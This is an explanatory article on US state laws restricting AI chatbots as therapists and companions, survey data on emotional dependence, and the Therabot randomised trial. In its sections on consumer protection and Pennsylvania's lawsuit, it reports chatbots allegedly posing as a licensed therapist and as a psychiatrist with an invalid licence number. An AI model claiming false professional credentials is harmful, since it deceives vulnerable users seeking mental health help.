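# Restrictions on AI chatbots as therapists, crisis counsellors and companions, and the evidence on emotional dependence

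## What chatbots do in therapy, crisis support and companionship

An AI chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots to look things up or get work done. Some also tell them about panic attacks, failing marriages and thoughts of suicide, and a smaller number come to regard one as a friend or partner. In recent years several governments have restricted these uses, and some companies have limited their own products. They fear that chatbots mishandle people in danger, that some pose as clinicians, and that some users come to depend on them emotionally. But human care is in short supply, and a person who confides in a chatbot at night may have nobody else to ask.

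Treatment means working on a condition such as depression, usually over weeks, with the aim that the person will no longer need help. Crisis support means responding to someone in immediate danger, often because of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life). It may last only minutes, and it can require escalation, which means passing the conversation to a human reviewer, a contact the person has chosen, a crisis line or the emergency services. Companionship means keeping someone company, and it has no natural end.

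A student who cannot sleep might open a chatbot at one in the morning and ask how to stop a panic attack. The chatbot takes her through a breathing exercise and asks what she was thinking just before the attack, much as a therapist might. She replies that she has failed her exams and that her family would be better off without her. Half an hour later, calmer, she asks the chatbot to stay and talk about a television series until she falls asleep. She has gone from treatment to crisis support to companionship in one app, with nothing on the screen to mark the changes. People in these three roles would respond differently: a therapist would sometimes contradict her, a crisis counsellor would drop every other subject to ask whether she was safe, and a friend might just keep talking.

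General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, handle a wide range of tasks. Companies design or market mental-health chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, to treat or support people with psychological problems. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) summarises the state's legal definition of a companion chatbot as a system capable of meeting a user's social needs, with some exceptions.

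People often seek companionship from chatbots that aren't sold for that purpose. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT, while only 8% had used Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional ties to a chatbot. The interviewees most often used Doubao and DeepSeek, both general-purpose assistants. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would therefore miss much of the use of chatbots for companionship.

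### How many people seek emotional support from chatbots, and why

Estimates of the share of US adults who use chatbots for emotional support range from a tenth to more than a quarter, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did one in five adults under 30 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). A smaller share of adults used them for companionship. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, so one in ten adults is about one in five chatbot users.

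KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and got a higher figure, with 16% saying they had asked AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Among those aged 18 to 29, it was 28%. But that includes people who had only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. The share who had talked through personal mental health concerns, as they might with a companion, was 9%, close to Pew's number. The Elon survey, from May 2026, uses the broadest definition and has the highest figure, 27% of adult internet users. It counts people who chat with AI for fun, as two-thirds of the group did. Only a fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI because they felt lonely.

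Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had.

The range is even wider for teenagers. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, based on a survey in autumn 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of them had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier. Of those users, 63% had not told anyone.

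*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports much lower use in England, where only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students surveyed used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those who did were also getting help from friends, family or professional services. RAND's sample included people as old as 21, and its question about ordinary bad moods probably drew in more people than one about mental health support would. It is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

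The best evidence on motives comes from questions about health in general, so it may not apply exactly to mental health. KFF found that 65% of people who had asked AI about physical or mental health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information or support, which is the closest the poll came to measuring the appeal of round-the-clock availability. It also found that 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, these two figures were 29% and 38%. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. In a separate West Health survey, 18% of recent users said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person.

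Many people use chatbots in place of care they cannot easily get. In the KFF poll, 42% of those who consulted AI about their mental health went on to see a professional. The poll cannot show how many of the others needed to, or would have done so without the chatbot.

### What emotional dependence means

Attachment to chatbots is much older than today's systems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

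Emotional dependence is a stronger condition than the secretary's. It means strongly needing the chatbot's emotional support and feeling distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Chen and colleagues similarly describe it as relying heavily on the AI to regulate one's emotions from day to day, and they found that it showed most clearly when something interrupted the relationship. Of their 52 interviewees, 33 described reacting badly when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them, and some compared the loss of their shared history to grief. The researchers had recruited people with emotional ties to a chatbot, 35 of whom called the relationship romantic, so these proportions don't show how common such reactions are among ordinary users.

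Neither frequent use nor attachment is enough to make someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A programmer may consult one forty times a day and not be upset when the service fails, and a person can be fond of a chatbot but manage well without it. Researchers also speak of problematic use, which a person cannot easily control and which harms other parts of life.

Loneliness may lead to dependence on a chatbot, follow from it, or exist without it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them used AI as a companion, and those who did were lonelier than the rest. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to the AI, the AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

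Questionnaires include separate questions about each of these things to try to distinguish them. Three questions from the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey are examples. The survey was an opinion poll, not a validated psychological scale, but its questions resemble those that researchers use.

| Question put to people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes | Answers | What it mainly captures |
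|---|---|---|
| How they would feel if they "could no longer talk to AI about personal matters" | 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit, 36% not at all | Need for the chatbot, the core of dependence |
| "I feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool" | 36% agreed | Attachment |
| "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone" | 38% agreed | Loneliness as a motive |

More respondents felt connected to an AI than would miss it a lot, and missing it a lot is milder than distress. A fifth had asked an AI to help them judge whether their use was healthy or dependent.

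A proper scale adds up each person's answers to several such statements, after statistical checks that the statements belong together. Chen and colleagues built one with 20 items and tested it on 673 Chinese users. The items fell into four groups: emotional realism (the sense that the AI really cares), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Separation anxiety comes closest to emotional dependence as defined here. The full scale measures the strength of a bond, and its designers deliberately took no position on whether the bond is good or bad for the person.

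People who call themselves dependent on chatbots do not always mean that they rely on them emotionally. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but as a group their scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence. They mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly and handed over tasks they could have done themselves. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, they gave a median answer of 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 was strong disagreement. These varied meanings may help explain why researchers dispute what share of users is emotionally dependent.

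### The legal handles

In American law, the four main legal bases for restricting chatbots in therapy, crisis support and companionship are medical-device approval, consumer protection, child protection and professional licensing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The maker must then meet the agency's safety and effectiveness rules, and usually needs authorisation before selling a new kind of device. Whether these rules apply therefore depends largely on what the maker claims. Woebot, which aimed to treat people with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy delivered through scripted replies, closed its consumer app in 2025 after serving roughly 1.5 million people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the closure to difficulties with FDA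 authorisation and to competition from systems such as ChatGPT. General-purpose assistants, whose makers do not claim to treat people, continued to answer the same questions.

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive or unfairly harm their customers, whether or not the product is medical. In December 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer agency, about "entertainment" chatbots that present themselves as companions or therapists. The law applies most clearly to false credentials. One lawsuit, for example, alleges that a Character.AI chatbot claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The law is weaker against a chatbot that discloses that it is a machine but gives bad advice.

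Child protection law depends on the user's age, so it can apply even without a medical claim or a lie. Under a 2025 California law, a companion chatbot operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take breaks. It is difficult to know which users are minors.

### What a therapist's licence adds

Professional licensing applies most directly to therapy. It reserves certain work and titles for qualified people. In California, for example, nobody may practise psychology or claim to be a psychologist without a licence. Licensing also imposes obligations on licence holders that a chatbot does not have.

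A marriage and family therapist in California must earn a graduate degree, complete about 3,000 hours of supervised experience and pass the required exams. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about psychotherapy and may apply it well, but no licensing board has examined it or can order it to work under supervision.

A therapist must also keep what patients say confidential, and in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot force its disclosure. No equivalent privilege covers conversations with a consumer chatbot. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. Users seem partly aware of this. In the Elon survey, only 31% had complete or a lot of trust that their conversations with AI were private, although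 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

Therapists may have to break confidentiality when a patient is a danger to themselves or others. Under the California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, a therapist whose patient poses a serious threat of violence to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, and many other states have adopted similar rules. When a patient is suicidal, professional standards call on the therapist to assess the risk and act on it, if necessary by seeking hospital care against the patient's wishes. A chatbot has no such duty of its own, and it responds to danger only as far as its provider has built a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. For some users, this is part of the appeal. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center called AI a place to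 vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action".

A therapist who neglects professional obligations can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. An injured user can sue the company behind a chatbot, but there is no licence for a board to revoke.

Health organizations disagree about whether existing licensing law already forbids therapy by chatbot. The American Psychological Association warned in its letter that chatbots may be escaping these laws because they are not human, and argued that the same prohibitions should apply to them. California's hospital and medical associations say that the law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI, and that a further ban could have unintended effects. Some states have expressly banned AI therapy.

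California's proposal, Senate Bill 903, passed the state Senate 39 to 0. As it stood in July 2026, it would have banned advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it exempted peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to be psychotherapy. It would probably not cover a general-purpose assistant that answers a student's question about a panic attack, as long as the assistant never calls itself a therapist.

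## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and the states that chose otherwise

Illinois has gone further than California's bill would have. Since 1 August 2025, its law has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let a chatbot talk to clients as a therapist would. Utah, which passed its law a few months earlier, allows mental-health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them.

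### What the Illinois act forbids

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act began as House Bill 1806. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the official record of the bill, lists Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam as its lead sponsors. The act took effect as soon as it became law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* forbids any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The Act defines therapy as a service meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. A service can count as therapy even if its users have no diagnosis, because the definition includes the word "improve".

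The act's definition of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and some psychiatric nurses. It leaves out physicians, and the act does not specify how its limits on AI apply to psychiatrists, who are physicians.

Clinicians may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, billing and routine messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and looking for trends in anonymised client data. They remain fully responsible for whatever the software produces.

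A clinician may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or take part in "therapeutic communication" with a client. AI may draft a treatment plan if the clinician reviews and approves it, but review does not make the other uses lawful. A psychologist who asked her client to practise with a chatbot between sessions would probably break the law even if she read every transcript, because therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress.

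Recording a session requires the client's agreement. If AI will use a recording or transcript, the clinician must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why. The client must then consent in writing, on paper or electronically, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

The act exempts religious counselling and peer support, in which people who have lived through a mental health condition or addiction encourage others without treating them. It also exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to offer therapy.

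The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, the state's licensing agency, enforces the act. It can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not provide for injured clients to sue under it.

### Three products under the act

An app marketed as an AI therapist for anxiety, with no clinician involved, is the clearest violation. Hiring therapists to supervise it would not make it legal, because the act bars them from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Neither would FDA authorisation or clinical evidence, because the act has no exception for them.

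The company could instead market the app as self-help, but the text is ambiguous about whether the exemption for "self-help materials and educational resources" would cover it. That phrase describes a workbook or a recorded course better than a program that asks users about their fears and adapts its replies. The company could answer that the exemption depends on what a product purports to offer, whatever its form.

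A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. A student who asks ChatGPT how to stop a panic attack is not responding to an advertisement for therapy, and an explanation of panic attacks resembles an educational resource. But ChatGPT also guides her through a breathing exercise and asks about her thoughts before the attack, which is closer to treatment. The act does not mention general-purpose assistants. Its definition of therapy seems to depend on a service's purpose, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any purpose. On that reading, the same replies are lawful from ChatGPT but illegal from a therapy app.

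A clinician's note-taking tool is the easiest of the three to keep within the law. A program that transcribes a session and drafts the notes counts as supplementary support, provided the client has consented. If the tool also suggests a next step in treatment, the therapist must review and approve it before using it. If the tool infers depression from the client's voice, the therapist may not use that feature at all.

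### Nevada, Utah and Tennessee

Nevada acted two months before Illinois. Governor Joe Lombardo signed Assembly Bill 406 on 5 June 2025, according to *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026). The law bars AI providers from offering Nevadans a chatbot built to deliver mental or behavioural health care, and from claiming or implying that a chatbot can deliver it. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. Because the law covers what a company builds and claims, a general-purpose assistant seems to fall outside it more clearly than outside Illinois's law, at least if its maker says nothing about therapy.

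Nevada also restricts the use of AI in state schools. Counsellors, psychologists and social workers there may use it to arrange appointments or tidy up notes, but not to assess from a student's words whether the student is in crisis. The law therefore excludes early-warning tools as well as automated counsellors. Clinicians elsewhere in the state may use AI for paperwork if they check the results.

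Utah's House Bill 452, signed on 25 March 2025, covers chatbots that hold private conversations like those a person would have with a counsellor, if a reasonable user would think the chatbot was offering therapy. It excludes scripted tools, such as guided meditations, and chatbots that only direct people to a human therapist. Chatbots covered by the law must identify themselves as AI before the first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers must label advertisements and may not choose them based on what the user has typed. They also may not sell users' health details or messages. The state's consumer protection division can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000.

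In Utah, a supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the division gains protection against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. That protection could be valuable, since California's hospitals argue that licensing law already prohibits therapy by AI. The state also gets a written account of each supplier's precautions, which Illinois has less reason to collect because it banned the product.

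As Lopopolo points out, Utah is relying on users to look after themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. Knowing this may not change much, since Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and confided in it anyway. Utah's limits on data and advertising do not have this weakness because they bind the supplier whatever the user believes.

Tennessee's law is narrower than any of these. According to Lopopolo, it bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, so an app that taught breathing exercises and never claimed to be a therapist could apparently still operate there.

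### Why published counts differ

At the end of July 2026, Lopopolo counted at least six states that had taken action against chatbots offering something close to mental health care. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed seven. Only Illinois and Nevada are on both lists.

| State | Lopopolo, July 2026 | Ruder, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ban | Ban |
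| Nevada | Ban | Ban |
| Tennessee | Bars posing as a licensed professional; not among the six | Ban |
| Colorado | Not mentioned | Ban |
| Maine | Not mentioned | Ban |
| Rhode Island | Not mentioned | Ban |
| Vermont | Not mentioned | Ban |
| Utah | Permitted, with disclosure and data limits | Not listed |
| New York | Permitted, with crisis safeguards for companion chatbots | Not listed |
| Texas | Investigation under existing consumer law | Not listed |
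| Pennsylvania | Lawsuit under existing licensing law | Not listed |

Lopopolo counted any state action, including an investigation and a lawsuit in states that had passed no new law. Ruder counted bans and included Tennessee. Tennessee would be excluded if "ban" meant only a law against a chatbot conducting therapy, as opposed to claiming a professional's title. The word is used too loosely to show how closely Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island or Vermont followed Illinois.

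Any total also goes out of date quickly, because legislators in 36 states introduced more than 70 bills on AI chatbots in the first three months of 2026.

### Enforcement under older laws

Pennsylvania has tried to apply its existing licensing law to chatbots. In May 2026 its Department of State sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator posing as a patient had found a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. It also offered to assess whether medication might help. The state asked a court to make the company stop its chatbots from acting as medical providers, and the company had until 1 September to respond.

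Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation in August 2025 into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which lets people build and talk to AI characters. He demanded internal records to find out whether the companies had deceptively marketed the services as mental health tools or misrepresented their privacy protections.

If Pennsylvania wins, states without a special law will have a model to follow. But this case is unusually easy because Emilie allegedly used a false title, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess the need for medication. The same law would be harder to apply to a chatbot that treated depression for months while repeating that it was not a clinician. Illinois set out to prohibit that kind of product.

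### California's Senate Bill 903

California nearly joined the states with a special law. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026, under the same title as the Illinois act. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists three sponsors: the California Psychological Association, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Behavioral Health Association. A Senate analysis adds a fourth, the union that represents many of the state's hospital therapists. The Board, which licenses several kinds of therapist, supported the bill on condition that legislators amended it.

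The bill was at first close to a copy of the Illinois ban. Its official digests show that the original version would have banned anyone from offering therapy, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it, and would have created civil penalties. By the final version, legislators had replaced this with a narrower ban on advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot.

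The rest of the final text covered AI in professional care. It would have barred providers from using AI, without a licensed professional's review and approval, to make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or decide how urgently someone needed help. AI would also have needed that review to hold therapeutic conversations with patients, unless the FDA had authorised the tool for that purpose and it complied with HIPAA.

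The bill was more permissive than Illinois's law. Developers who could satisfy the FDA could have lawfully offered their products to patients, although Woebot's history suggests this would have been difficult. Clinicians could have used software that detects emotions if they approved the results. The bill also excluded general wellness education from its definition of therapeutic communication, which would have made a breathing exercise easier to defend legally.

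The bill also offered clinicians some protection. Employers would have been responsible for making sure that any AI they required or authorised complied with the law. Therapists would not have faced discipline under the bill for faults they could not control in software they had to use. In Illinois, the clinician is fully responsible for the AI's output, with no such exception.

Screening was the most contested part. The final text would have allowed AI to give a patient a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, but not to interpret it without a licensed person's approval. Many clinics use the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Software could have reported a score of 16, but would have needed approval before telling the patient that this indicates moderately severe depression or moving her to the front of the queue.

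The California Hospital Association opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. The final text exempted scheduling and simple scoring, but not sorting patients by urgency. Sorting is probably the part of screening where automation would save the most time, but a mistake there could leave someone in danger waiting.

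According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on a bill that would preserve professional judgment with fewer requirements. The legislature rarely overrides a veto, although SB 903 had easily exceeded the two-thirds of each house needed to do so.

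The reported objection has little to do with companion chatbots that claim to be therapists. The clause on those chatbots failed along with the rules for clinics and hospitals because they were in the same bill.

Newsom also signed AB 1979 on the same day. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs their decisions, and it bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed people. It also brings health-care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law, which narrows the privacy gap that HIPAA leaves. Nonalgorithmic notes that Newsom vetoed a companion measure, AB 2575, which would have added protection for clinicians who override a program's advice.

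### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban worry most about safety. Someone in severe distress has trouble judging advice, and wrong advice can be fatal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that purported therapeutic advice from companion chatbots had led to tragic outcomes. In a statement published by Senator Padilla's office, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, described cases in which AI had recommended the wrong type of treatment for patients. Her examples came from workplace software, so they are better evidence for having a clinician check the output than for banning consumer apps.

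Opponents can reply that a general ban treats tested and untested products alike. Therabot, a chatbot built by university researchers, reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, but a company still could not lawfully offer it as therapy in Illinois. A legislature worried about safety could instead require evidence, as SB 903 did through its exception for FDA-authorised tools.

The Illinois ban may also hinder the research that would settle the matter. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres until 2030. Researchers would need approval from an ethics board, real-time monitoring for crises and licensed professionals ready to intervene. But the bill would allow AI only as an addition to professional care, so researchers could not use the exemption to test a chatbot on its own, which is how people without a therapist would use it.

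One argument for requiring a licensed therapist is that someone is then accountable for the treatment, since a therapist, unlike a chatbot, can lose their licence. Padilla said of AI that "it cannot be the professional itself".

That works only if the person understands the tool. Senator Padilla's office cited an American Psychiatric Association survey in which 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI. Padilla's office used the figure to support regulation, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on a clinician's approval. A therapist who approves a plan without knowing how the software tends to fail may add little safety. Fines and lawsuits can also hold companies responsible for their products, but neither requires anyone to follow a particular client's progress.

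Deception is the easiest problem to prove. California's Senate privacy committee described serious concerns about platforms whose chatbots claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists, and Emilie is an alleged example. Almost nobody defends such claims. A law against false titles, such as Tennessee's, addresses them directly while allowing honest products to stay on the market. Concern about deception therefore does little to justify the wider Illinois ban. To defend the ban on those grounds, a supporter would have to argue that any chatbot conducting something like therapy misleads its users about how much it understands or cares, even when it identifies itself as a machine.

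### The case against a ban

For many people the alternative to a chatbot is no care, which may be why uninsured adults in the KFF poll were more likely than insured ones to consult AI about their mental health. A ban takes away a cheap service without increasing the number of therapists. For someone with mild anxiety and no insurance, a mediocre chatbot might be better than a long wait for care.

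Supporters answer that poor treatment can be worse than none, particularly if it persuades a seriously ill person to put off seeing a clinician. This argument is strongest for people with severe illness and weakest for those who want to practise a well-understood exercise. Apart from its exemption for self-help, the Illinois act does not distinguish between the two groups.

Critics also suspect therapists of protecting their incomes, and there is some basis for this in Illinois. *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes a statement of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". But the act's own purpose section mentions only the people who seek therapy.

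In California, professional associations sponsored SB 903. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) reported that its members lobbied more than 60 legislators and senior staff for SB 903 and for AB 2511, a bill on the pay gap between mental health providers and comparable medical providers. AB 2511 failed in committee.

Therapists may know the risks better than most legislators do, even though they have an interest in the outcome. Hospitals have a financial interest on the other side, since automated screening could save them staff time. Suspicion of the therapists' motives is more useful as a reason to examine particular clauses. A rule that a clinician must check a diagnosis has an obvious purpose for patients. It is harder to see how patients benefit when Illinois prevents a psychologist from supervising a chatbot between sessions, unless supervision cannot make the chatbot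 safe.

The most practical objection to the ban is that users will move to general-purpose assistants. The Elon University survey found that most people who talk to AI about personal matters already use them. If Illinois drives out a specialised app with a crisis protocol and a narrow set of exercises, its users can ask a general-purpose assistant the same questions, and the ban barely covers those assistants. The companies that comply may be the ones that took the most care over treatment.

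Some users may go to a therapist, a friend or a crisis line instead. Woebot's closure shows that a specialised service can disappear, but not where its users went. A ban also stops companies from telling people that a chatbot is an adequate substitute for a therapist, which might keep some people looking for human care. The gap is still large. To close it, a legislature would have to regulate how ChatGPT answers a frightened student who never asked for therapy, and neither the Illinois act nor SB 903 clearly did so.

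## The Therabot trial and the tests of chatbots as therapists

How much patients lose under Illinois's ban depends on how well chatbots work, which clinical trials measure. In the best-known trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot. The trial was the first randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance) of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. Unlike Woebot's scripted app, a generative chatbot composes its own replies, so its developers cannot check beforehand everything a patient might read.

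### How the researchers built Therabot

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began the project in 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes two early failures. The team trained the first version on conversations from online support groups, hoping it would learn to encourage people. When the researchers typed that they felt depressed, it replied with hopeless statements of its own. They trained the second on transcripts of educational therapy videos, and it picked up the clichés of therapy. It would reply "Mm hmm, go on", and usually by the fifth question it had traced the user's problems to a parent.

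The team then wrote its own training material. Over three years, more than 100 people wrote hypothetical situations and suitable replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test distressing thoughts and change unhelpful habits. The researchers fine-tuned existing language models on these dialogues, continuing the models' training to change how they responded. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), a review of such systems, identifies the models as Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, whose developers had released them for others to adapt.

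Many people get something like therapy from AI by telling a general-purpose assistant to act as a therapist. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that this is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies. The Therabot trial could not test this, because it had no group assigned to a general-purpose assistant.

### The trial and its results

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 of them. The other 104 were a wait-list control group, who would receive it only after the trial. For the first four weeks, the app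 prompted its users daily to start a conversation. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but received no prompts.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* sets out the main results. For anxiety and weight concerns, the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups relative to the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is.

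| Symptoms | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27 points) | Fell 6.13 points with Therabot, 2.63 on the wait list | Fell 7.93 points with Therabot, 4.22 on the wait list |
| Anxiety | *d* = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | *d* = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns | *d* = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | *d* = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) publicised larger figures, with average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Those percentages compare Therabot's users with their own earlier scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. Depression scores on the wait list fell by more than half as much as they did with Therabot. The difference between the groups at eight weeks, about 3.7 points, is the better estimate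 of the effect of having access to the chatbot. That difference is still useful, because a drop of five points is enough for a patient to notice, and the average Therabot user improved by more than that while the average person on the wait list did not.

The eating disorder result is the least certain, because its confidence interval at eight weeks runs from almost no effect to a very large one. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (2026) points out that the people in that group were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one. The trial is therefore more relevant to prevention than to treating anorexia or bulimia.

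The participants also differed from typical patients. They had answered an advertisement, and about 60% had a university degree. Around a quarter were already receiving medication, psychotherapy or both.

### The bond with the chatbot

On average, participants used Therabot for about six hours and sent it 260 messages. Heinz and colleagues measured the therapeutic alliance, the trust between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals. It is one of the better predictors of success in human therapy. Therabot's average score, 3.59, was close to the scores outpatients give human therapists. Participants rated its similarity to a real therapist at 4.9 out of 7.

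Some users gave Therabot a nickname, and several told it they loved it. The researchers had trained it to ask such users why they felt that way, and not to return the affection. Jacobson told Hepburn that patients need some attachment to benefit, and that he had seen no sign of problematic use in the trial. He thinks good therapy is tiring, which discourages overuse. But Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

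A high alliance score does not show whether any participants had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers set out to measure symptoms, alliance, engagement and satisfaction, but not distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who was not involved in the project, told Valley News that constant access may itself encourage dependence. He takes emergency calls from his own patients but deliberately does not answer questions between sessions.

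### What a wait list cannot show

People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without it, which is a common problem in testing treatments. The wait list let the researchers subtract this improvement, because it should happen equally in both groups.

The trial could not isolate the effect of the therapy. Therabot's users received daily prompts, had something new to do and expected it to help. They knew they were getting the treatment, and they rated their own symptoms. The researchers tried to keep their contact with the two groups similar, but people on the wait list had no equivalent to the hours that users spent talking with Therabot. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told The Star that talking to ChatGPT, or even playing Tetris, might have had a similar effect.

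Jacobson replied that the comparison was "reasonable enough", since most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment. It is a good way to test whether Therabot is better than nothing. But by 2025 a person without a therapist could already use ChatGPT for free, so a trial would need to compare Therabot with what people use now to show that it was worth building or exempting from a ban. Heinz and colleagues themselves called for future trials with an active control, a comparison group that also does something that could plausibly help.

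### What the staff did

The Therabot team read every message to and from the chatbot in near real time. The Star reported that staff approved Therabot's messages before users saw them, but according to The Mental Elf's account of the published paper, staff reviewed the messages after they were sent. Staff contacted a participant if a reply needed correcting.

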